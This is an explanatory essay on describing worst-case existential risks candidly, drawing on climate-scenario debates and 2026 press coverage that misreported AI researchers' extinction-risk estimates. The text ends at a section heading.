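# How to discuss worst-case existential risks candidly without losing sight of their importance

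## The two ways of misdescribing a worst case

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Researchers who study these risks worry mostly about things that people do or may soon be able to do, such as nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The field is young, and most later work starts from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002). He also noted that humanity probably faced no significant existential risk before the mid-twentieth century, apart from a species-destroying comet or asteroid.

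The worst case of an existential risk is very bad, often unlikely and always uncertain. A speaker can understate it by leaving it out or playing it down because it is unlikely or unproven, or overstate it by presenting a possibility as a prediction. Imprecise terms make both mistakes easier.

### What counts as existential

Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) changed "extinction" to "premature" extinction. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks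 more briefly as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a worldwide collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia with no way out.

The word "potential" is contested. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. This puts a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year, and they suspect that many people would reject the comparison. The objection doesn't apply to extinction itself, but it gives speakers a reason to name the outcome they mean (everyone dead, or civilisation gone for good) rather than rely on "existential" to convey it.

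Extinction, collapse and a very large disaster differ greatly in scale. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) defines global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. In a population of about eight billion, a loss of that size would kill two billion people and leave six billion. That would be a terrible disaster, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom likewise doesn't count a conventional world war or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential. He calls disasters from which humanity could recover "endurable", but adds that the label does not make them acceptable.

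A collapse of civilisation is an existential catastrophe only if it is global and permanent. Bostrom (2013) expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who claims a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why recovery would fail. A claim of extinction needs even more support. In Scientific American, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes his team's study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who take the danger seriously, set a similar standard of proof. They say an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, biological survival and adaptation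 would all fail.

A worst case is the most severe outcome that a speaker has reason to treat as possible. It need not be the most severe outcome imaginable, and for many dangers it is far less severe than extinction. Its magnitude is how bad it would be, and its probability is how likely it is within a stated period and under stated conditions.

Probability here describes someone's evidence, so a danger can be real in this sense even if it later turns out that nothing could have happened. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding at the time had to act on what they knew.

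Confidence, or how far the speaker trusts the evidence and reasoning behind the probability, is another separate matter. An engineer with a century of river records and an analyst studying a technology nobody has built yet may both say "one per cent". Another year of data would change the engineer's figure little, while one good objection might change the analyst's tenfold.

### Why magnitude and probability pull apart

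Technical risk assessment traditionally multiplies magnitude by probability. The risk consultant Peter Sandman (2004), in *Worst Case Scenarios*, gives an example that shows both the use of this product and its oddity. Suppose that a technology has one chance in a million of killing ten million people. Its expected toll is

0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10 deaths.

To a mathematician, a technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten thousand people is as great a risk as one that is certain to kill ten, because the expected toll of each is ten deaths.

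Nobody experiences the two technologies as equal, and there is a good reason for that besides squeamishness about numbers. The first technology will almost certainly kill nobody, but it might kill ten million people. The figure of ten deaths is an average over many repetitions. A million such technologies with independent risks would produce about one disaster between them, or ten deaths per technology. An insurer can rely on averages like this because it holds many small risks, but humanity has only one run, and the average describes neither possible outcome.

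Sandman calls magnitude and probability "psychological antagonists". High magnitude is a reason to take precautions, and low probability is a reason to dismiss the risk. Most people find it hard to keep both in mind, so they focus on one. Those who are already angry or afraid tend to focus on the magnitude. People who feel apathetic or hopeless treat the low probability as a reason to stay uninvolved. People in the middle often focus on whichever one the speaker neglects, which Sandman compares to a seesaw.

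His main case comes from an American rule that requires industrial plants to work out their worst possible accident and tell the neighbours about it. When managers insisted that the accident was too unlikely to worry about, the neighbours usually dwelt on how terrible it would be. If managers instead kept returning to the number of people the plant could kill, someone in the audience would eventually ask whether the accident wasn't very unlikely. This is a consultant's observation, not a controlled experiment, and most of his clients wanted to calm people down. Still, it should worry anyone who wants to warn people, because talking only about how awful the outcome would be invites the reply that it will never happen.

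### Understating and overstating

A speaker who understates the worst case of an all-out nuclear war might say, "Nobody has proved that a nuclear war could end civilisation, so there is no point in frightening people with the idea." The first half may be true, but the conclusion treats missing proof as evidence of safety. Bostrom's 2013 paper argues that difficulty in quantifying a probability does not imply that the risk is negligible.

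A speaker who overstates might say, "The next nuclear war will finish off the human race." This presents a possibility as a forecast and leaves out several conditions (how large the war is, what it does to the climate, whether any survivors can feed themselves). Sienicki and Sienicki warn against the same mistake in discussions of AI, where many scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest of it. For example, showing that a system could cause serious harm does not show that it could kill everyone.

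A candid description of the same war would include both how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is: "An all-out nuclear war could end civilisation for good. I think most such wars would not, but the effects on climate and food are uncertain enough that I can't rule it out."

Understating a worst case deprives the audience of the chance to prepare, to press for precautions or to disagree with the experts about what is tolerable. Officials often defend their silence by saying that people would panic. Sandman replies that people almost never panic when told candidly about an unlikely disaster, and that officials are usually afraid of disagreement instead. He cites research by the National Institute for Chemical Studies, in which telling a plant's neighbours what to do in an emergency, and what the responders would do, tended to calm them. Talking about the worst case even lowered their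 estimates of its likelihood. A plant manager may welcome that effect, but it is less welcome to someone who thinks the public already underestimates a danger.

A speaker who understates the worst case may lose credibility. People who learn of it from someone else will ask why they weren't told before. If the disaster happens, people will follow officials' guidance only if those officials had warned them.

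Overstatement wastes attention, which Ord calls "scarce and precious". Worse, it can lead people to accept dangerous actions. Cremer and Kemp worry that people will use the prospect of catastrophe to justify such actions, and a listener who mistakes a possibility for a certainty will find it harder to object. The speaker also loses trust. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide published on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that an audience is easy to alienate if the risk seems overblown or the precautions seem to run against its interests. It adds that an organisation that has been wrong before will meet more suspicion the next time, even if it is right.

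With existential risks, these penalties fall unevenly. Someone who predicts that the world will end by a certain year faces ridicule when the year passes, but if extinction does happen, nobody will be left to criticize those who dismissed the danger. Bostrom similarly remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since he could not collect whether he won or lost. Speakers who want to avoid public embarrassment therefore learn to fear overstatement more than understatement, regardless of which is more common.

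People disagree about which fault is more common. In the climate literature, Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have explored catastrophic scenarios too little. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agree that such scenarios deserve study. But they reply that scientific reports and public debate already give them too much prominence, and that overemphasising the likelihood of calamity has been dangerous in the past.

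### Schneider's double ethical bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known account of being pulled both ways. He first sketched it in the journal *Climatic Change* (Schneider, 1988), where he set a scientist's loyalty to caveats against the wish to see the world a better place. He argued that anyone who acts on that wish must openly admit their values. The version people quote comes from a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine.

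In that interview Schneider said that scientists' duty to the scientific method is in effect a promise to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and qualification. But scientists are also human beings, he said, and most of them would like to reduce the risk of a potentially disastrous change in climate. To do that they need broad public support, so they have to capture people's imagination, which takes a lot of media coverage. He said they therefore have to offer frightening scenarios and simple, dramatic statements, and make little mention of their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist has to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

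Critics have often quoted the passage without that ending, as proof that Schneider recommended exaggeration. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, a prominent opponent of environmental pessimism, went further and attributed to Schneider a sentence he had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", in the newsletter of the American Physical Society. Simon told the editor of the mistake after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied with the whole statement and complained that even Simon's corrected quotation was out of context. He wrote that he had been describing a pressure that short media appearances put on everyone who makes them, and that he disapproved of the idea that the ends justify the means.

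The complete text supports him, though not perfectly. A reader without the context could take "We have to offer up scary scenarios" as advice, and he ends with a hope but doesn't explain how to achieve it. He does explain in his reply, where he says scientists should look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and should publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can find the caveats. He also asked them to say which of their probabilities are subjective, and to separate the scientific questions of "what can happen" and "what are the odds" from "what to do", which is a choice about values.

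The metaphors seem to be the stronger half of this. Most people who hear a ten-second clip will never open the book, as what happened to his own interview suggests. The qualification was the easiest part to cut because it came last, in a separate sentence.

### No record to check against

For ordinary hazards, counting outcomes can correct both errors. If a forecaster gives many rivers a ten per cent chance of flooding this year, about one in ten should flood, and anyone can see afterwards whether the forecaster was too gloomy or too calm. Bostrom observes that human attitudes to danger grew out of this kind of trial and error, with epidemics, earthquakes, wars and poisonous foods. Counting can't correct estimates of existential catastrophe, because humanity has never had one and could not learn from it afterwards.

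For natural risks, humanity's long record of survival offers a partial substitute. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Precipice* summarises Ord's argument that humanity has lived through some 2,000 centuries of asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, so the total risk from such sources is probably below one in 2,000 per century. If the risk *r* is the same in every century, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *r*)^2000. That chance is about 37% if *r* is one in 2,000, so survival would be no surprise, but only about two in a billion if *r* is one in 100.

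No such calculation is available for risks that people have created recently. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, and the more powerful AI systems and engineered organisms that worry researchers do not exist yet. Bostrom says humanity has "no track record of surviving" these threats.

The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from milder versions of the same event, models, and near misses. Ord recounts one near miss from 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American warships were dropping warning charges around a Soviet submarine. Its captain, out of radio contact and unsure whether war had begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their consent would have been enough, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The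 episode is evidence about how a nuclear war might start, but it provides little evidence about whether such a war would kill everyone. A count of past nuclear wars would also leave it out, treating 1962 the same as a year in which nobody came close to firing a nuclear weapon.

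## Choosing which scenarios to discuss

With no past catastrophes to count, a speaker has to decide how extreme a worst case to describe and which milder, more likely scenarios to present with it. For example, someone discussing sea level rise by 2100 can honestly mention half a metre or two metres. An audience that hears only the lower figure may build its sea walls too low, and one that hears only the higher figure may mistake it for the forecast.

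Climate scientists have argued publicly about which scenarios to discuss. They work from a shared set, so anyone can count how often each scenario appears in the literature.

### The *Climate Endgame* exchange

*Climate Endgame*, published by Luke Kemp and ten colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022, called catastrophic climate change "a dangerously underexplored topic". It cited a text-mining study of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, which found that they cover warming of 3 °C or more too little, given how likely it is. Another study found that the reports increasingly focused on warming of 2 °C and below. In a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate, only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine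 and conflict. None of the IPCC's fourteen special reports was on catastrophic climate change. *Climate Endgame* blamed the international targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, which drew research towards low warming, and a scientific culture in which researchers would rather seem dull than alarmist.

"Climate Endgame" focused on the possibility that warming will be worse than expected, without claiming that catastrophe was likely. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 °C, but the paper noted an 18% probability of more than 4.5 °C. Warming could also do damage indirectly, by setting off wars, making food and financial systems fail together, or leaving people unable to recover from some other disaster. The paper projected that by 2070 about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, compared with 30 million today.

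Burgess and colleagues responded in October with their own count of the emissions scenarios mentioned in the IPCC's reports on climate impacts. About half of the mentions in the two most recent reports were of RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5, the most extreme scenarios available. (The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre.) In a longer essay on the exchange, *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke added that a Google Scholar search for 2022 found about 20 new studies a day using one or the other. The letter also criticized SSP3-7.0, the scenario behind the two-billion projection, because it describes a world in 2100 that still runs heavily on coal and has no climate policy.

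Burgess and colleagues offered SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-end scenario, for which the IPCC projects 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. In economic models, that much warming causes damage equal to roughly 2 to 15% of world output. Even in the most pessimistic of the standard economic pathways, income per person more than doubles in most countries by the end of the century. Burgess and colleagues still expected severe local harm.

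In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) objected that counting high-emission scenarios is a poor way to measure attention to catastrophe. An emissions scenario describes only what people put into the air. Whether this ends in catastrophe also depends on how the Earth system responds, how bad the impacts are, how fragile societies are and how people react. Modest warming could therefore be catastrophic if the world is fragile, while a robust world might avoid catastrophe even under high warming. They added that modellers usually stop at 2100 and so miss what comes later.

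The reply seems right on this point. If a paper used RCP8.5 to estimate wheat yields in one province, Burgess and colleagues' method would count its scenario as extreme, even if the paper contained nothing about famine, war or state collapse. A literature can therefore include many very-high-emissions scenarios with almost no discussion of catastrophe. The 9% figure measures this lack of discussion more directly, although it covers only health research, and the main review stopped at 2013. The text-mining result is weaker than it looks, because "too little, given how likely it is" depends on how likely 3 °C or more was thought to be. Each side also cited counts from its own earlier work.

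But Burgess and colleagues had a good point about the emissions. *Climate Endgame* presents the figure of two billion people in extreme heat as a projection, and readers need some knowledge of the field to see that it assumes both high emissions and rapid population growth. Including a milder projection beside it would have helped.

### Five layers, and two very different sums

The reply contained a small calculation that shows how much can hang on the way a scenario fits together. Kemp and colleagues supposed that each of their five layers (emissions, Earth system, impacts, fragility, human response) had a 99% chance of going tolerably well. If the layers are independent, and a failure in any one of them is enough for catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is

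1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%,

which they rounded to 5%. Pielke called this a simple mathematical error. In his view the risks along a cascade multiply, which gives

0.01⁵ = 1 in 10,000,000,000.

Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Kemp and colleagues calculated the chance that at least one layer fails, and Pielke calculated the chance that all five do. The answers differ by a factor of about 500 million because the two sides assume different mechanisms, and neither assumption fits very well. One failure is probably too few to cause a catastrophe, because extreme emissions kill people only through their effects on the climate, harvests and institutions, but five is more than necessary, since a fragile society might collapse under ordinary emissions. The results also depend on whether the layers fail independently. If all five always failed together, both methods would give 1%. The 99% figure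 was only an illustration, so nobody should quote either result as the risk of climate catastrophe.

They also disagreed about the effects of discussing extreme scenarios. Burgess and colleagues' strongest example is the inaccurate forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which they said contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy, with up to 100 million coerced abortions. They also cite an international survey in which 45% of young people said that thoughts of climate change harmed their daily lives, but this figure does not show whether exaggeration was the cause. Kemp and colleagues replied that models of nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow a nuclear war, had strengthened disarmament efforts. Against this, Pielke quotes the historian Lawrence Badash, according to whom the Reagan administration took over the idea and claimed that its arms build-up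 was preventing the disaster. The models may well have moved the public but not the White House, and these examples do not show how often a frightening scenario leads to good policy.

### The retirement of the highest-emission scenarios

Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the makers of this emissions scenario took it from around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather and his colleagues say it was always meant as a worst case, but many scientists came to present the same scenario as "business as usual", partly because the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them communicated badly.

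Criticism of the scenario grew from about 2017, when two researchers questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. It had become a political target by May 2025, when a White House executive order listed it among examples of the previous government's misleading use of science (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, in *Factcheck*).

In April 2026, the scientists who design the standard climate scenarios dropped SSP5-8.5 from the set that modellers will use for the next IPCC assessment. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) published the new set in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Their new High scenario is meant to have the highest emissions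 they consider plausible. They attached no probabilities to any of the scenarios and called plausibility a subjective judgement.

The final versions came out by September. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives a central estimate of 3.3 °C of warming in 2100 for the High scenario, which has about half the cumulative carbon dioxide emissions of its predecessor. The top scenarios of the previous three IPCC cycles all reached 4.6 to 4.9 °C. The new Medium scenario, in which today's policies continue, reaches 2.9 °C.

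In May 2026, after the new set of scenarios appeared, President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios and has published no such admission. Pielke (2026) made a different overstatement in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, welcoming the change as a correction of research built on "impossible futures". Van Vuuren and colleagues had called the emissions implausible, and they define a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood is not negligible, so an implausible future can still be possible.

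The revision vindicates Burgess and colleagues about the most extreme emissions. It is less kind to their suggestion that SSP2-4.5 could stand for the high end. Hausfather and colleagues, working from a preliminary version of the Medium scenario, found a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 2.1 to 3.7 °C in 2100. That nearly matches the 2.1 to 3.5 °C of SSP2-4.5, so what the letter offered as a high-end scenario now sits about where current policies lead. (Pielke still disagrees. He considers the new High scenario implausible too, mainly because of its population assumptions.)

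Kemp and colleagues also said that lower emissions might still produce the temperatures of the old extreme scenarios if the climate responds strongly or emissions go on for longer. The new figures support this. Under the High scenario, warming in 2100 ranges from 2.5 to 4.4 °C. Under Medium, the chance of 4 °C or more is only about 2% in 2100, but Hausfather's September article puts the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at one in four. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, an association of teams that build such scenarios, also notes that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

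A badly chosen worst case can also make progress look greater than it is. The University of Melbourne's *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* presents the retirement of RCP8.5 as a sign of progress because "we've avoided the worst-case scenario". Measured from RCP8.5, expected warming has fallen by 1.7 °C. Hausfather and colleagues think the average of the old no-policy scenarios, about 3.5 °C, is a fairer starting point. From there, the improvement is about 0.7 °C, which is still substantial but less than half as much.

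### How the IPCC handles an outcome it cannot rule out

The physical science volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) uses the category "low-likelihood, high-impact" for extreme outcomes that don't belong in the main forecast. Their probability is low or not well known, but their effects on society and ecosystems could be large. Examples include the collapse of an ice sheet and warming far above the range that the panel considers very likely.

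The report's treatment of sea level illustrates the category. The panel's ordinary projection is that by 2100 the sea will likely (a chance of at least 66%) stand 0.44 to 0.76 metres above its 1995–2014 level with intermediate emissions, and 0.63 to 1.01 metres above it with very high ones. The panel then gives an extreme case, which it labels "low confidence". Under very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave.

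The 2-metre figure is about twice the top of the likely range, and it is given for a specific date. A coastal engineer can plan for that, but not for something as vague as "catastrophic sea-level rise".

The emissions condition is SSP5-8.5, so the panel made no such statement about a world that cuts its emissions. People who repeat the 2-metre figure often leave out this condition, and the omission has mattered more since April 2026, because the scenario designers now consider SSP5-8.5 implausible. The danger from ice sheets remains, because ice responds to heat, and by 2150 the new High scenario roughly matches the warming of the old RCP8.5. But modelling groups have only just begun their full simulations of the new scenarios. For now, an honest speaker who uses the 2-metre figure has to add that it assumes emissions higher than the scenario designers now consider plausible.

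"Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or disputed, though readers can easily take it to mean "unlikely". The panel gives no probability for 2 metres. Some researchers think that the breakup of the floating ice shelves that hold back Antarctic glaciers would expose ice cliffs tall enough to collapse under their own weight, one after another. Others doubt that this would happen fast enough to matter by 2100.

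"Cannot be ruled out" would be nearly useless on its own, since the same is true of many silly stories. The panel's wording is better because the panel also gives its reason, the uncertainty about ice sheets, and readers can judge whether that reason is good.

Baylor Fox-Kemper, who helped lead the chapter on oceans, ice and sea level, explained the thinking in Brown University's *Q&A* (2023). He said earlier IPCC reports did not capture deep uncertainty, meaning processes that scientists find physically plausible but can't put a likelihood on. Comparing many models does not help if all of them may treat the same process wrongly. He imagines a town that is told to expect 1 metre of water, builds a 1.25-metre wall, and then gets 2 metres. He also worries that people will spend money or abandon their homes over a danger that never comes.

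### Tests for including a scenario

The sea-level statement belongs in the report because someone can explain how the rise would happen, people who build sea walls need to plan for it, and nothing yet known rules it out. These reasons also apply to other dangers.

The most important thing about a scenario is its mechanism, meaning the steps that lead to the outcome. Van Vuuren and colleagues had to supply one for their High scenario. Nationalism and regional conflict turn governments towards security and away from trade, climate policy collapses, and renewable energy stops getting cheaper, perhaps because the materials become scarce. Readers may find this unlikely, but they can argue with each step. *Climate Endgame* offers a partial mechanism for famine. In the four main maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86%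 at 4 °C. It offers much less for human extinction, and names two popular science books as the closest attempts to work out how extinction or global catastrophe could come about. A speaker who relies on *Climate Endgame* can therefore present widespread crop failure as a worst case, but should say that nobody has yet laid out the steps to extinction.

Planning for a scenario is useful evidence that it is worth discussing, because planning costs money. Bettis, Dietz and Silver note in *The risk of climate ruin* (2016) that insurance companies must hold capital against the risk of their own ruin. A company that does this has little basis for telling its shareholders that ruin isn't worth discussing. If a government stockpiles medicine for an epidemic or a port raises its walls for 2 metres of water, the people who would suffer have a strong claim to hear about that scenario.

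The fact that people plan for a danger is a stronger reason to discuss it than a lack of planning is to leave it out. A danger that nobody plans for may be imaginary, or planners may have neglected it. Kemp, Xu and colleagues complain in *Reply to Kelman* (2022) that disaster managers routinely take unlikely extremes seriously while climate analysts rarely do, and that hardly anyone does so for collapse or extinction. Discussing only the scenarios that people already plan for would permanently exclude every neglected catastrophe.

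Van Vuuren and colleagues checked whether the supply of fossil fuel rules out their High scenario. That scenario would burn considerably more than the known reserves that companies can extract at current prices and with current technology, but considerably less than the estimated total resources, so there is enough fuel in the ground if prices or technology change. Doubts about coal come closest to ruling out RCP8.5. Falling energy costs and new policies also count against it, but those trends could reverse. The main objection is that nobody has a believable account of how emissions would get so high from present trends. Pielke calculates that under RCP8.5's successor, the world would emit 128 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels and industry in 2100, compared with 71 billion under High.

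Scenarios chosen for drama tend to get details wrong. *Climate Endgame* mentions simulations in which low clouds over the ocean break up and add about 8 °C of warming. This starts only at very high concentrations of carbon dioxide, which seemed as if they might be reachable by 2100 under the old emissions scenarios. The top of the current range has about half the cumulative emissions of the old one, so a speaker who used the cloud result to warn of more than 10 °C of warming this century would need some other route to those concentrations. The result belongs in a discussion of what scientists don't understand about the climate.

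The opposite failure is to present too mild a scenario as the worst case, which is easier to miss because it sounds reasonable. Suppose an official cites the IPCC and tells a coastal town to prepare for a worst case of 1 metre of sea level rise by 2100. The IPCC does give that figure, and the mechanism behind it is sound. But it is the top of the likely range for very high emissions, and a likely range can leave up to a third of the probability outside it. The same report explains how the rise could reach 2 metres, which no known fact rules out. The official may reasonably decide that 2 metres is too unlikely to spend money on, now that the emissions behind it look implausible, but the town should hear both figures and the reason for choosing the lower one.

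## Stating the outcome, the date and the conditions

When an official tells a coastal town that the sea could rise 2 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high, the warning includes an outcome, a date and a condition. The town also needs to know how likely this is, even if scientists can say only that they can't rule it out, and who made that judgement, in this case the IPCC. People then know what would have to happen for the warning to come true, and whom to question about it.

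### What goes missing with each part

A sentence missing one of these parts still sounds complete, so the omission is easy to overlook. Without the date, the warning about 2 metres is almost useless to the town, because the IPCC expects the sea to rise at least that far over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5 °C. Without the condition, the warning would apply to every possible future.

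A probability can mislead readers when the outcome is described vaguely. The Irish Times describes a study in which forecasters and other experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%. The same group gave 2.1% for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of the population. If a journalist shortens this to "a 2.1% chance of AI catastrophe", readers who take "catastrophe" to mean extinction will think the group's estimate of extinction risk is more than five times higher than it is.

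Officials and companies use the word just as loosely. When the speaker of the New York City Council asked AI companies in October 2026 to quantify their worst case, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that she didn't know. She added, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, that it didn't matter whether the chance of "something catastrophic" was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. A listener could take "something catastrophic" to mean a hacked power grid or the death of everyone.

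Davila Montenegro (2026) points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that putting a date on a warning adds claims to it. A prediction of human extinction by 2030 needs more support than a prediction of dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. It also needs arguments that someone will deploy those capabilities, that they will defeat the safeguards, and that they will wipe out humanity by then.

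He also calls the phrase "could kill us all" conditional, but "could" expresses a possibility, not a condition. A condition is what the possibility depends on, such as companies continuing to build more powerful systems. A warning can include either without the other.

People are probably quickest to leave out who made the judgement, because "experts fear" is shorter. But that phrase may mean one researcher's guess, a survey of thousands, or one person's account of what colleagues say in private.

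### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large AI model. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes the thread at length. Coxon wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

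He was reporting other people's beliefs. He gave an outcome and a date but no number, and readers have to look for any condition in the rest of the thread, where he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI more capable than the cleverest humans).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a follow-up, he said the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

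According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers think their work "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years.

The next day, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the three statements one after another. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026), citing Axios, said all three researchers had warned that AI could kill everyone "before the decade is over". The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* opened with the same claim, worded as "by 2030", but later gave Hubinger's figure with the correct time period.

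So far this is loose but defensible. Hubinger had written "Jacob is correct here", so he apparently agreed that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. The mistake came when writers attached his number to Coxon's date, which produced a forecast that neither man's post contains. Chen (2026) did this in the headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, but correctly reported in the first paragraph that Hubinger had put the odds above 10% within the next decade.

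| Statement | Outcome | Period | Likelihood | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | Everyone killed | By the end of the decade | "Could" | People building AI, according to Coxon |
| Hubinger's post | All humans killed | Within the next decade | More than 10% | Hubinger |
| Marks's post | Extinction or something similarly bad | In the next few years | "Could" | AI developers, according to Marks |
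| Chen's headline | "Us" killed | By 2030 | 10% | Coxon |

An Irish Times columnist merged the two in the same way later in the month. The columnist wrote of a more than 10% chance that all humans would be killed by the time of the next football World Cup, and attributed "that specific forecast" to a whistleblower at Anthropic. The whistleblower was Coxon, while Hubinger still worked at Anthropic. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) got the name right but wrongly called Hubinger a former employee.

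The word "decade" probably caused much of the confusion. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away and Hubinger's "next decade" lasts ten, but a hurried reader could miss the difference because both phrases use the same word. Some people might take "the next decade" to mean the 2030s. If Hubinger had written "by September 2036", the two dates would have been much harder to confuse.

### How much the merger changes

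Suppose, purely for illustration, that Hubinger's figure were exactly 10% over ten years and that the danger were the same every year. From September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years, so the chance of extinction by then would be

1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4%,

which is less than half the figure in Chen's headline. In fact Hubinger doesn't seem to think that the danger is the same every year, since he considers present models a low risk and fears later ones. His estimate for 2030 might be close to zero, or nearly as high as his estimate for 2036 if he expects superintelligence very soon. Nobody can work it out from what he posted. All that follows is that it can't be higher than his ten-year figure, so the merged version is a stronger claim than the one he made.

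Some reports also dropped "more than". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the ten years but gave a flat 10%. "More than 10%" is a minimum, so someone who thinks the chance is 40% can say it truthfully. The Irish Times column ends by putting the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at "almost 90 per cent", which treats the minimum as an estimate and gets the period wrong.

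Maxwell's summary also added a condition, saying the chance was 10% "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post has no such condition, and his number seems to cover everything that might happen in the next ten years, including the possibility that the safeguards work. If there were an even chance of adequate safeguards, and extinction could happen only without them, a 10% risk without safeguards would be only a 5% risk overall. On these assumptions, the added phrase halves Hubinger's estimate, even though it sounds like harmless caution.

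Other outlets reported Hubinger's claim accurately, so the short news format didn't make the errors inevitable. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gave the speaker, the "more than 10%" figure and the ten-year period in its opening sentence, though its headline left out the period. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put all three in its headline. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* also noted that the figure was Hubinger's personal view and that Anthropic had not adopted it.

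Even the careful versions repeat an ambiguity in Hubinger's own wording. "A more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans" literally means the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which is at least as high as the chance that it does so, and perhaps much higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) removed the ambiguity by reporting his odds "of human extinction", which is surely what he meant. A speaker who gives a probability doesn't also need "could" to express uncertainty.

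### The testimony in New York

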